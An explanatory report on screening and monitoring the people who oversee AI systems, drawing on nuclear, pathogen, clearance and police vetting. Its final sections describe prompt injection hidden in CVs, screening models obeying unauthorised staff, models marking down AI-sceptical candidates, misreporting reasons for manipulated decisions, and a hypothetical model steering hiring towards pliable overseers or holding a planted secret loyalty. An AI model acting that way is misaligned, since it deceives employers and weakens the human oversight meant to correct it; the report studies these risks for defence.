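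The key would also have to distinguish between kinds of defiance, because someone who disobeys every instruction is no safer in an oversight post than someone who obeys them all. An engineer who sends a suppressed test result to a regulator is doing something very different from one who posts model weights online to protest against secrecy. A good dilemma would therefore specify whom the candidate has already told, what happened next and what information an outsider needs.

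Like other situational judgment tests, such a test would be better at showing who knows when to refuse than who will actually refuse. In the Amsterdam experiment, far more people expected to report the study than actually reported it.

A developer can at least check whether its test excludes dissenters by giving it to people who have refused to sign a false safety record in fields such as aviation or medicine. If many of them failed, the developer should change the questions or the scoring key. If they passed, that would remove one good reason for not using the test, though it would not prove that the test predicts courage.

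### How candidates react

Applicants don't seem to mind integrity tests very much. OPM notes that some find them invasive or irrelevant to the job, but strong negative reactions are rare. QIC-WD, citing two meta-analyses, reports that applicants view them moderately favourably, about the same as personality tests.

One of those meta-analyses was less encouraging. *Applicant Reactions in Selection* (Anderson, Salgado and Hülsheger, 2010) sorted selection methods into three groups by popularity. Interviews and work samples were in the top group, personality tests in the middle, and honesty tests at the bottom with personal contacts and handwriting analysis.

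It is less clear whether good candidates withdraw. The other meta-analysis, *Applicant Reactions to Selection Procedures* (Hausknecht, Day and Thomas, 2004), found that people who think well of a selection process report stronger intentions to accept a job offer. But intentions are a weak predictor of what people do, and someone who badly needs a job will put up with an irritating questionnaire.

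An experienced evaluator with three other offers has less reason to put up with screening she dislikes. She might accept a dilemma about a disputed test run, because it resembles her work, but resent being asked whether most cashiers steal. A long disclosure form about her finances and foreign relatives, or the possibility that her employer might one day inspect her personal phone, could put her off more than either question. The developer could ask candidates who withdraw for their reasons, preferably through someone outside the company, and compare their work with that of the people who stayed.

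## Vetting and monitoring in nuclear, pathogen, intelligence and police work

Nuclear plants, weapons sites, pathogen laboratories and intelligence agencies have long had to decide whom to trust with dangerous things. They screen applicants much as an AI developer might screen its overseers, but they also keep checking people after hiring them and have procedures for revoking their access. There is little evidence about how well most of these measures work.

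### Nuclear power plants

US nuclear plants have vetted staff under a federal rule since 1991, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Access Authorization*. The current version, *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, covers everyone who may enter a plant's protected areas without an escort. It also covers armed guards and people who could affect the plant's safety through a computer, even from home. Also covered are the officials who decide who gets access, who could let in anyone if they were corrupt.

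An applicant first consents to the checks in writing. The plant confirms her identity, asks employers about the past three years, reads her full credit history, looks for a criminal record and talks to people outside her family about her reputation. It also tests her for drugs and alcohol and gives her a standardised psychological test. A licensed psychologist or psychiatrist sets the thresholds in advance, and anyone whose scores suggest a disorder has a clinical interview. Reactor operators and others in critical jobs have the interview whatever they score. The test screens for mental disturbance that could make someone unreliable. It does not measure integrity, so a dishonest person who is mentally healthy could pass it.

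After that, she and her colleagues watch each other for worrying behaviour. Everyone with access takes a course on recognising it, passes an exam, repeats the training about once a year and must report concerns. She must also report her own arrests. Her supervisor reviews her every year and has to interview her if they seldom meet. The plant repeats the criminal and credit checks within five years. For people in critical jobs, including network administrators and the managers who grant access, it repeats those checks within three years and the psychological assessment within five.

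Every 31 days, a manager must also reapprove the list of people who still need to enter each of the plant's most sensitive areas. This takes little work and doesn't require judging anyone's character. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice promise to review access to model weights only every six months, which would leave an engineer who changed teams in January with access until July.

A reviewing official at the plant decides who keeps access and must suspend access for anyone whose reliability seems doubtful while investigating them. A worker who loses access can learn the reasons, add information and ask for an impartial internal review, but he stays out in the meantime. Plants share their records, so a worker refused at one plant can't enter the others, even with an escort, unless he goes through the whole process again and passes. This stops a saboteur from moving to another plant,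 but one plant's mistake can also keep an honest worker out of the others.

It is hard to tell how much sabotage these checks prevent. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes a 2012 incident at San Onofre, a Californian nuclear plant, where engine coolant was found in the oil of a backup generator. An insider, who would have passed the checks, apparently put it there. The generator would have failed in an emergency, though the reactors were shut down at the time. One such case in a large industry could mean that screening works very well, or that there are very few saboteurs to screen out. Researchers can't compare US plants with and without vetting, because all of them vet their staff.

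This gap in the evidence may soon matter more. In *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), the NRC proposed replacing many detailed security rules, including some on access, with performance-based standards that would let a plant choose its own methods if they worked well enough. But a regulator that has never measured how well current checks detect dangerous people will struggle to judge whether a substitute works as well.

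### People who work with nuclear weapons

The US Energy Department has stricter rules for people who handle nuclear weapons or the most sensitive quantities of weapons-grade material. *Human Reliability Program*, another part of the Code of Federal Regulations, allows managers to nominate other dangerous posts for the programme, but they must first consider whether tighter physical or administrative controls would make the nomination unnecessary. If so, they must adopt those controls where practicable. An AI developer could sensibly follow the same order, asking whether an engineer needs to be able to copy model weights before investigating her finances and friendships.

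Everyone in the programme needs a high-level security clearance and must requalify every year. The annual process includes a supervisor's review, a medical examination, an interview with a psychologist and a check of the person's security file. Participants also take a written psychological test at the start and every third year. They have random drug and alcohol tests at least once a year, and anyone who fails to appear within two hours counts as having refused. Anyone off sick for five days in a row must see a doctor or psychologist before returning to normal duties.

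Supervisors look for 13 kinds of concern, including deceitful behaviour, repeated financial irresponsibility and unusual stress. One kind covers failure to comply with work directives and hostility towards authority, so a technician who refused an unsafe order could come under the same heading as a careless one. RUSI complains that some guides to personnel security contain long lists of warning signs that seem to be based on little more than guesswork. It does not single out the Energy Department, but there appears to be no public study showing which of the 13 concerns predict sabotage or theft. The programme's firmest evidence is about present impairment, such as a breath test showing that someone has been drinking today. There is no comparable test for whether someone plans to steal plutonium.

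A supervisor who reasonably believes that someone is unreliable must remove him from the work immediately and tell management within 24 hours. The temporary removal does not count as a finding against him and is not in itself a reason to cut his pay. Supervisors may find it easier to act on a doubt if a colleague won't lose pay as a result.

If the department then revokes his certification, he can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, call witnesses and bring a lawyer at his own expense. A senior official can review the judge's decision. At the hearing, he has to show that the revocation was clearly wrong or that extraordinary circumstances justify an exception, and the judge must resolve any doubt against him. This harsh standard is easier to defend for someone who works on warheads than for an AI evaluator, whose employer might have other reasons for wanting to remove her.

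### Dangerous pathogens

US law restricts access to "select agents", which are pathogens and toxins that could seriously threaten public health or agriculture. Anyone who needs access undergoes a Security Risk Assessment, in which the FBI checks government databases for reasons to exclude them, such as a serious conviction, illegal drug use or links to terrorism. In 2009, approval lasted five years, and the FBI automatically learned if an approved person was arrested. It had also begun rechecking approved people against its databases about every six months. The laboratory's responsible official, or either of two federal agencies, could withdraw access at any time.

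By 2009 the government had processed 31,349 applications and refused 192, about 0.6%, according to the National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009). Of the refused applicants, 58 appealed and 22 won. Because appeals could correct only factual errors, it seems that more than one refusal in ten was a mistake. The refusal rate may have been low because laboratories turned away unsuitable people before they applied, or because the assessment was too lenient. The council pointed out that nobody could tell which, because nobody knew how many dangerous people had applied. It recommended letting appeals consider circumstances, such as how long ago an offence took place.

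After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the US government considered requiring a national reliability programme for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, like those for nuclear weapons. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government, recommended against it in *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009). The board reviewed psychological tests, credit checks, medical examinations and full security clearances, and found little evidence that any of them identifies insiders who might do harm. Psychological tests can detect major mental illness, but the board thought it extremely difficult, if not impossible, to use them to detect malevolent intent. A credit check would show debts for half the graduate students in a laboratory, and nobody had a rule for judging how much risk a debt implied.

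The board also worried about driving away good scientists. A talented young researcher with other options might avoid the field, and work on vaccines would suffer. AI evaluators have other options too, so a developer should take this concern seriously, though the board predicted this effect and did not measure it. The board favoured engaged leadership, meaning managers who know their staff, take security seriously and make people willing to report problems. Many of the experts it consulted considered this the best defence. But their opinion was the main evidence for it, so the board held its preferred remedy to a lower standard than the ones it rejected.

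In 2012 the government created a top tier for the most dangerous biological agents, including anthrax, and required laboratories that hold them to assess people's suitability before granting access and to keep assessing it afterwards. This is close to the National Research Council's earlier suggestion to limit any extra checks to the few agents that pose the highest risk.

### Security clearances

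A US security clearance allows someone to see classified information. The applicant fills in a long form about their past, investigators check records and interview people, and an official called an adjudicator weighs the results. The adjudicator follows 13 guidelines on subjects such as foreign influence, finances, drug use, personal conduct and the handling of protected information. Each guideline describes what raises a concern and what reduces it. An applicant who is paying off $40,000 of debt from a hospital stay has a much better chance of approval than one who ran up the same debt by gambling and hid it on the form.

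This flexibility is fairer than automatic exclusion, but it makes the outcome depend more on the adjudicator. An agency can suspend a clearance if it learns something worrying. The holder normally gets written reasons and a chance to reply and appeal before losing the clearance permanently.

Until recently, the government re-examined most clearance holders only every five to ten years. In Britain, RUSI reports that the standard clearance still needs a formal review only after ten years, and the highest level after seven. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, which draws on decades of US defence research, reports that some convicted spies had seen the five years between reviews as an opportunity to misbehave. Some had spied more intensively as the next review approached, planning to leave the government before it took place.

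The same article contains the strongest evidence about initial screening. Of more than 200 Americans convicted of espionage-related offences since the Second World War, all but one appear to have joined without intending to betray anyone. This suggests the original investigators were mostly right to pass them. It also fits Martin and Mercer's finding that most known insiders turn after they join. However, the figures leave out spies nobody has caught and anyone who would have spied but failed the screening or never applied.

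The warning signs investigators look for can also go out of date. The National Research Council cites a defence study of about 170 American spies. Of those who began spying in the 1980s, 74% did it only for money. Only one person who began after 1990 did, while 58% of that later group had relatives or close friends abroad. Investigators running credit checks would have had much more to find in the earlier group. The later group is too small to justify suspecting everyone with relatives abroad, and most such people never spy.

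Since 2018 the US government has been replacing periodic reviews with continuous vetting, in which computers regularly check records such as arrests, finances and travel, and alert an official when something changes. An arrest in March can then reach the security office in days instead of years. Two things limit how much it can find. It depends on records, so it will not notice a grievance that someone never writes down. The government has also struggled to build it. MacGlashing, in *Closing Insider Threat Gaps*, reports that the main computer system, originally due in 2019, should now be complete by the end of fiscal 2028. (Her company sells software for managing clearances.)

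There is no good estimate yet of how many betrayals continuous vetting prevents. It clearly finds some facts earlier, but officials still have to decide what a new debt or a foreign trip means. Statistical models offer limited help because spies are so rare. Known spies make up about one in 100,000 of the more than 20 million people who have held clearances since the war.

Revoking access quickly matters most when someone is about to lose their job. MacGlashing describes how Opexus, a government contractor, hired twin brothers as engineers despite a decade-old conviction for crimes that included hacking the State Department. The company learned of the conviction in 2025 and called a meeting to dismiss them. Within minutes, one brother reportedly used his still-active access to delete dozens of federal databases. An ordinary criminal records check would have revealed the conviction at hiring.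 Even without that check, switching off the brothers' accounts before the meeting would have prevented the damage.

### Ivins, Manning and Snowden

In autumn 2001, someone sent anthrax spores through the US mail, killing five people and infecting 17 others. The FBI eventually focused on Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an Army laboratory in Maryland, who killed himself in July 2008 before prosecutors charged him. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010, concluding that he had acted alone. No court tested that conclusion, and the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

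A panel of psychiatrists and other experts later read Ivins's sealed medical records under a court order. According to Lawfare, it concluded that his decades-long history of mental problems should have disqualified him from getting a clearance or working with dangerous pathogens. ProPublica's *Secret Reports* notes that he had a diagnosable mental illness when the Army hired him in 1980. Good Morning America's *2001 Anthrax Attacks Preventable* reported the panel's finding that staff could have obtained the disqualifying information from his medical record. But Ivins did not disclose his illness on medical forms, and officials did not follow up.

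The military granted Ivins a security clearance in September 2004, three years after the anthrax letters, and did not require periodic reinvestigations until 2009, according to CBS News. He kept his access to the strain of anthrax used in the attacks until November 2007, when the FBI searched his house. He lost access to all laboratories in March 2008, after failing to report an accident immediately.

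The panel's view seems to contradict that of the biosecurity board, which doubted that psychological screening could find a dangerous insider, but the two are easier to reconcile because the panel already knew whom to look for. Many scientists have had psychiatric treatment and harmed nobody, and no panel member believed that a profile of a typical bioterrorist exists, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012). The panel recommended making the release of medical records a condition of a clearance, The Washington Times (2011) reported. That might have exposed Ivins, but it might also have discouraged him from seeking help, as he had done by 2000 according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How did anthrax suspect Ivins keep security clearance?* (2008), and leaving a patient untreated does not make him safer.

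Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents to WikiLeaks in 2010. Her distress had been visible at work. Months earlier, she had overturned a table during a counselling session, and a sergeant wrote memos about her instability. Her unit, which was short of analysts, did not suspend her access until May 2010, after she punched a colleague. By then she had already sent most of the documents. Her outbursts were a reason to get her help and move her to other work, though they did not show that she was leaking. The more direct failure was technical, because she could copy secret files onto an ordinary rewritable disc and carry it out.

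Edward Snowden, who gave journalists a large collection of secret documents in 2013, had shown fewer outward signs of trouble. He had worked for the CIA and then for contractors at the National Security Agency (NSA). *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2013 that the company that reinvestigated him in 2011 had not properly checked his account of a past security violation and had learned little of significance from anyone except his mother and his girlfriend. A better investigation might have raised questions, but his job as a systems administrator mattered more because it let him reach and copy files unrelated to his own work.

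Manning and Snowden said they wanted to expose wrongdoing, and many people regard them as whistleblowers. Checks on debts and criminal records are not designed to find that motive, and an AI developer should not want to exclude everyone who has it. The developer can limit mass copying of files, whatever the motive, and give staff a credible way to raise concerns.

### Why people ignore warning signs

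*Seven Science-Based Commandments* reports that in most insider cases, especially malicious ones, someone noticed worrying behaviour but either did not report it or reported it to someone who handled it badly. People don't want to inform on a colleague or get them fired. They also fear retaliation, are unsure what to report, or assume someone else already has.

Managers also have reasons not to act on warning signs. Bunn and Sagan describe the case of Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist who shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. For years he had defended suicide bombing in front of colleagues and supervisors. But removing an officer took a great deal of time and paperwork, and the Army was short of psychiatrists. Each posting kept its own detailed files on his behaviour, which the Army destroyed when he moved on. The reports that went with him to his next posting were all positive,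 partly because a bad rating would have caused trouble for whoever wrote it.

An AI developer could easily reproduce these conditions. If a gifted engineer keeps opening files he does not need, his manager may be reluctant to report him when a launch is three weeks away and he is the only person who understands the training system. Reporting works better when it leads to something milder than dismissal, such as a conversation or a temporary change of duties. The Energy Department's rule on temporary removal has this advantage. But colleagues can also misuse reporting, for example to retaliate against an evaluator who has just delayed a product.

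### Planted wallets and staged bribes

Some police forces test honesty by giving officers an opportunity to be dishonest. In one version, an investigator posing as a member of the public hands an officer a wallet she claims to have found, and the department checks whether all the cash reaches the property office. In another, an undercover driver offers a bribe. A department can test officers at random or test those it has received complaints about. The EU Code's "personnel integrity testing" may mean something similar.

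New York has used such tests for decades. In a 1973 exercise, about 30% of the officers who received a "lost" wallet kept the money. In 2001, ABC News ran the same test on 20 officers in New York and 20 in Los Angeles, and all 40 handed in the money. Neither sample was large, and the exercises differed in other ways, so they do not prove that officers became more honest. By 2001, officers also knew that any stranger holding a wallet might work for internal affairs. That suspicion makes the test a better deterrent but a worse measure of character, because even a dishonest officer has a good reason to hand in the wallet if he thinks he may be being tested.

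These tests record conduct instead of answers on a form, so no one can use a chatbot to pass them. But each tests how an officer responds to only one temptation, and an officer who returns every wallet may still lie in court to protect his partner.

The tests also damage trust, because officers resent a department that lies to them to see whether they will steal. An investigator who presses too hard may induce an offence that would not otherwise have happened. Testing AI overseers carries further risks. If a developer sent fake journalists to tempt its staff, an evaluator who later received a real document about a suppressed danger might take it for a trap and ignore it. The developer would also learn which employees were willing to talk to outsiders. Tests aimed at particular suspects do less damage to general trust, but someone outside the suspect's chain of command should approve them,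 or managers could use them against critics.

### Electronic monitoring of staff

Monitoring software can record what employees type, which files they open and how long they are away from their desks. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes*, Ravid, White and colleagues (2023) pooled 94 samples with more than 23,000 people. They found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, although employers often expect it to improve both work and conduct. Monitoring increased stress whatever form it took, though staff had better attitudes towards their work when it was open and less invasive.

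Watching people may make some of them behave worse. For *Stripped of Agency* (2023), Thiel, Bonner and colleagues surveyed more than 100 US employees and found that those under monitoring were more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions and steal office equipment. The survey could not show that monitoring caused this, because employers may monitor people more where they already misbehave. The researchers then gave about 200 other employees tasks on which they could cheat, and the half who were told they were under electronic surveillance cheated more. The researchers attribute this to people feeling less responsible for their own conduct when they know somebody is watching. The effect was weaker among people who thought their employer treated them fairly.

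These studies mostly concern ordinary work and minor misconduct, so they provide little evidence about the effects of logging who copies a model's weights. Such a log covers only a few actions, and the company can use it to stop a theft or trace one afterwards. Recording an evaluator's every keystroke, by contrast, adds stress to a job that needs careful judgment, and it might discourage her from writing a frank note about a model if she thinks a product manager could read it. A developer can get most of the security benefit by monitoring sensitive systems closely, without monitoring the rest of its staff's work.

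### Two-person rules

A two-person rule prevents anyone from carrying out a dangerous task alone. The US military uses it for nuclear weapons, and requires each person to be able to recognise a wrong or unauthorised step by the other. After Snowden's disclosures, the NSA announced a two-person rule for its systems administrators. The draft SL5 standard includes one for critical operations on model weights.

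Suppose that 1 in 100 engineers would steal a model's weights, and that copying them requires two people. If the company picks the pair at random and one engineer's honesty is unrelated to the other's, the chance that both would steal is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. This is 100 times lower than the risk with one engineer, a far larger reduction than any integrity test achieves.

A two-person rule helps less if a thief can choose his partner. If each person has a 1% chance of being willing to steal, the chance that a thief in a team of 40 has at least one willing colleague is 1 − 0.99³⁹, or about 32%. The risk of approaching an honest colleague is a deterrent, but a company should still assign the second person itself and change the pairs often.

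Force can defeat the two-person rule even when both people are honest. In 2004, thieves took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where opening the vault required two managers. Bunn and Sagan recount that the thieves took the families of two managers hostage and forced the managers to open the vault. Prosecutors later accused one of the managers of taking part, but he was acquitted. A third approver in another city, who could delay the operation and call the police, would make such coercion harder.

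A more ordinary weakness of the two-person rule is inattention. A second engineer who has approved 200 routine requests may approve the next without reading it, especially if the first engineer is her friend or boss. The rule also takes time and staff. NSABB's *Public Consultation on Personnel Reliability* recorded a general lack of support for it in pathogen laboratories, where it puts a second person at risk of infection.

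For AI oversight, it matters whether the two people are under the same pressure. Two executives whose bonuses depend on the same launch provide barely more protection than one. Requiring a second signature also does more to stop an action than to reveal an omission. If an evaluator leaves a bad test run out of her report, a colleague who reads only the report will sign it in good faith. To notice the omission, he needs the complete log of test runs and enough time to compare it with the report.

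## How AI systems can influence who is chosen to oversee them

A developer that uses AI models in hiring may end up using a model to help choose that model's overseers. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes employers who draft job advertisements with one AI system, screen applications with another and perhaps use an AI avatar for the first interview.

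Suppose Maya, an experienced evaluator, applies for a job at a frontier AI developer. She writes in her CV that people should check important AI outputs themselves. An AI system could affect her chances at six points.

| Stage | What an AI system could do | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement | Describe the job in a way that puts her off | Indirect |
| CV ranking | Rank her below an equally good candidate | Many experiments |
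| Test writing | Produce a scoring key that marks down her answers | Argument only |
| Interview scoring | Rate her answers too low | Field experiments, but not on oversight posts |
| Summaries of references and checks | Leave out or distort a fact | Indirect |
| Appraisal after hiring | Mark her down for disputing a model's output | Argument only |

### Before anyone applies

A manager might first ask a chatbot whether to use AI in hiring at all. *BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in 12 languages with mirrored statements, some favouring AI-assisted hiring and others hiring by people alone. All ten leaned towards AI assistance. That may be the better choice, but a manager should get the advice from a source other than the product that would assist with the hiring.

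The wording of a job advertisement can affect how applicants are screened as well as who applies. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a study by Sivakaminathan and Musi in which advertisements in male-dominated fields stressed leadership and technical expertise, and ChatGPT repeated that emphasis when it judged CVs. If a model advertised Maya's post as a job for "a fast-moving partner to our product teams", she might not apply, or she might score badly against that description if she did. Nobody seems to have tested this for oversight posts.

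### CVs written by the same model

Language models tend to prefer their own writing. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, collected 2,245 CVs that people had written before chatbots became common, and had several models rewrite the opening summary of each. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one. After adjusting for writing quality, the researchers found that the larger models chose their own summaries 67 to 82 percentage points more often than the human ones. GPT-4o had the 82-point gap, which is equivalent to choosing its own version about 91% of the time.

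Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations, with four of every ten CVs selected for interview. Candidates who used the screening model to write their CV summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own. Models' preference for their own summaries was weaker and less consistent when the alternative came from another model. GPT-4o, for example, tended to choose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own.

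The models in that experiment saw only the opening summaries, which probably made style matter more than it would in real hiring. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of those models scored the applications out of 10, giving 414,000 evaluations. When the evaluators saw only the letter, the most popular writer, Gemini 3.5 Flash, gained an average of 0.45 points. When they also saw the CV, the largest average gain for any writer was 0.12 points.

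Some self-preference remained even when evaluators also saw the CV. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave its own letters an extra 0.22 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gave its own essentially no extra points. Both effects are small compared with the average gap of 2.25 points between strong and moderate candidates when the evaluators judged them on their CVs alone. In the worst pairing of writers and evaluator, about two of 25 strong candidates lost their places to weaker ones because of which model wrote their letters.

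Pagan and colleagues traced most of the effect to readability and how closely a letter matched the job advertisement. They found little sign of any other hidden signature, so the effect seems to be a preference for a certain style of writing. It could still hurt Maya if she writes her own application and the developer screens it with its own model. She could avoid much of the disadvantage by using a chatbot, though willingness to use one is an odd criterion for choosing evaluators.

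### Race, sex and the order of the pile

The direction of demographic bias has changed between generations of models. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models pairs of applications identical except for the candidate's name, and asked whether to invite each person to a telephone interview. The test of racial bias used 24,024 pairs per model. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, invited candidates with typically White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with typically Black names. This was slightly more than the 1.6-point gap an earlier field experiment found among large US employers.

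Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3 points, and four showed no clear gap between Black and White names. The pattern for sex was similar, with GPT-3.5-turbo favouring men by 1.92 points and most later models favouring women, in one case by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or sex.

Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, simulated screening with a different kind of system, language models that retrieve the CVs closest to a job description. Some of these models discriminated substantially, especially against Black men. A developer therefore can't assume that its own system is fair because a study had favorable results for a different one.

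A model can also be fair on average but judge individuals erratically. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models on 210 invented CVs and found no overall bias by name. Yet GPT-OSS-120B gave two CVs that differed only in surname scores of 55 and 78 out of 100. When comparing two CVs, all four models chose the stronger one more often if it came second, and two chose it less than half the time when it came first. The order in which a model reads the CVs could therefore affect Maya's chances more than her name does.

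### Hidden text and instructions from staff

Some applicants add text to a CV that software can read but a person can't see. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports such text in about 1% of 196,682 real CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ. More than 90% of the hidden passages contained no instruction to the software. They were mostly lists of skills and similar padding.

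Hidden text in an application for an oversight post gives a developer evidence of what the candidate did, which a questionnaire doesn't provide. Someone should still check that the text isn't a formatting accident and ask the candidate about it.

When Roy and colleagues planted instructions in CVs with no protection in place, three of the four models frequently followed them. Clearly marking the CV as material to assess greatly reduced this in two models, but Nemotron-3-Ultra continued to follow the instructions.

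The same experiment tested improper requests from inside the company. Without explicit rules about who could change the criteria, the models obeyed 65% of requests from unauthorised staff to drop a requirement and shortlist a candidate. Explicit permissions cut this to 6%, and marking the request as the user's own text cut it to about 1%. An insider who wanted a friend in an oversight post might therefore find it easier to get the screening software to shortlist the friend than to persuade a colleague to do so.

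### Candidates who insist on human checks

The finding most relevant to Maya concerns candidates' attitudes to AI. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026), Mao, Guo and colleagues rewrote the introductions of 566 real CVs so that the same person sounded trusting of AI, sceptical of it, neutral, or uninterested. The sceptical version was polite and professional, and stressed verification and human oversight. Seven models then compared the versions in pairs.

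Each figure in the table is the percentage of comparisons the trusting version won minus the percentage it lost. Zero would mean no preference.

| Model | Two versions of the same candidate | Two different candidates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55 | 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 53 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51 | 5 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 45 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 42 | 19 |

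All seven models marked down the sceptic when the candidates were otherwise identical. When the candidates had different qualifications, the effect nearly disappeared in most models. Maya would probably lose to an equally qualified rival but beat a clearly weaker one.

Some of the preference for AI-friendly CVs could be reasonable, since knowing how to use AI is a real skill. *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026), an experiment with 1,725 people who had hired staff, found that human recruiters value it too. But the sceptical candidates also knew about AI, and Mao and colleagues, who examined one model, GPT-4o, by occupation, found a similar pattern even for chefs and fitness staff. The experiment did not include oversight posts. A model told that the job was to check on AI systems might raise Maya's score for the same words that lowered her score elsewhere.

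### Tests, interviews and references

If a model writes Maya's situational judgment test, it can influence both the dilemmas and the scoring key. In the invented item about the monitoring tool, replacing one of the three experts reversed the ranking of Anna and Ben. A model that supplied one of the three ratings could also reverse it. No published experiment seems to have tested whether models write keys that favour compliant overseers.

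Some evidence suggests that AI helps with interviews. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (2025) reports two field experiments in which an AI system interviewed candidates and gave recruiters a report. Candidates shortlisted with the help of these reports passed a later human interview 17.5 to 20 percentage points more often than those shortlisted from CVs alone. The human interviewers did not know which method had selected each candidate. The estimates are imprecise, and passing another interview is weak evidence of honesty. Three-quarters of the people invited to the AI interview did not complete it, which would be a serious loss for a developer with few qualified candidates.

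Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, reviewed 40 representative works on recruitment AI and found none that established that a system could safely make the final decision. That is a good reason to keep people in charge, but they often work from summaries. Suppose a candidate's former manager writes, "She delayed two launches, and she was right both times." A summary that says "some concerns about delays" would make this praise read as criticism. A summary of a background check could similarly mislead by mentioning an arrest but not the acquittal.

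Models sometimes misreport the evidence behind a decision, though no study appears to have measured how often they do this with references. Roy and colleagues found 93 cases in which an improper instruction reversed a model's decision. In all 93, the model's stated reasons also contained a new error or contradiction, compared with only 0.4% of cases in which the decision stayed the same. The model might, for example, record a missing qualification as present. A panel that reads only the model's reasons could therefore approve a manipulated decision because those reasons support it.

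### When agreement becomes the standard

Overseers as a group could become more compliant even if no person or AI system intends it. Suppose a developer rates alert reviewers by how often they agree with a monitoring model. The developer has 50 careful reviewers, who dispute 10% of the model's verdicts and catch 80% of its mistakes, and 50 easygoing ones, who dispute 2% and catch 20%. Every year it replaces the 20 reviewers who disagree with the model most often, and half of the new reviewers are careful.

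| | At the start | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewers | 50 | 10 |
| Average agreement with the model | 94% | 97% |
| Model's mistakes that reviewers catch | 50% | 26% |

Quality has improved by the developer's own measure, but the reviewers now catch about half as many mistakes as before. Rewarding speed could have the same effect, since disputing a verdict takes longer than accepting it. These figures are invented, and real reviewers would also change their behaviour once they learned what the company rewarded. The drift would be harmless if the disputes were mostly wrong, so a developer needs to know who was right before it treats disagreement as a fault.

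Developers have selected people before by how often they agreed with the developer's own staff. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI chose contractors to rate the answers of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Candidates ranked model answers and flagged sensitive text, and OpenAI compared their choices with its own researchers'. It used a flexible cut-off of about 75% agreement, along with a writing exercise and a question about which groups' sensitivities the candidates could recognise.

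This example shows that agreement is a natural thing to screen for, because it indicates whether someone has understood the task. It does not show drift towards a model, because the contractors were screened for agreement with people. OpenAI also consulted contractors who had not taken the screening test, and their preferences between models were similar to those of the screened contractors. This suggests that the screening did not greatly narrow opinion, although both groups came from the same suppliers.

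Mao and colleagues tried to estimate how drift would affect decisions. They used GPT-4o to simulate company boards voting on sound and flawed proposals, with all five members of each board holding the same attitude to AI. Trusting and sceptical boards both approved 97.5% of the sound proposals. The trusting boards also approved 86.5% of the flawed ones, compared with 14.9% for the sceptical boards. But no real directors took part, and the prompt for the sceptical members told them that human oversight was "non-negotiable", so the simulation largely measured how well GPT-4o follows instructions.

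### A model that prefers pliable overseers

More worryingly, a model could favour lenient overseers because they suit its own aims, or those of someone it secretly serves. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that organisations doing high-stakes work should treat AI models as potential insider threats, because models could misuse their authorised access. A model that helps with hiring has similar access to decisions about who joins the workforce.

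The argument depends on the model having an aim that influencing the choice of overseers would serve. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes test models that researchers deliberately built with a narrow secret loyalty. This shows that people can create such models, but not that one would arise by accident or that its loyalty would lead it to influence hiring.

The model would also have to recognise pliable people, which is hard. In the Amsterdam experiment on the unethical study, the main personality measures did not distinguish the students who complied from those who refused. A model could tell little about how pliable Maya is from her CV alone, but it might do better if it could read years of her messages and reports, particularly when deciding on promotions.

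The AI system's advice would then have to change what people decide. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to shortlist candidates of similar quality for 16 occupations. Participants chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates without AI advice, but when the advice favoured one group, they chose that group up to 90% of the time. This experiment makes the effect of advice on decisions the best-supported part of the argument, although it concerned race and gave participants only four minutes for each shortlist.

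An AI system's preference for certain candidates could go unnoticed. A consistent preference would be statistically detectable across thousands of applications, but it might not be across 30 appointments to oversight posts, because chance could explain the pattern.

A developer could test whether a model prefers compliant overseers for itself by giving it the same two CVs, one compliant and one independent-minded, for three posts: overseeing the model itself, overseeing a competitor's model, and auditing a bank. A general dislike of sceptical language should affect its choices for all three. If the model favoured the compliant candidate only for the post overseeing itself, that would be much stronger evidence of a motive. Nobody appears to have published this comparison. Finding no such pattern would be reassuring but not conclusive, since the model might behave differently if it recognised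 the test.

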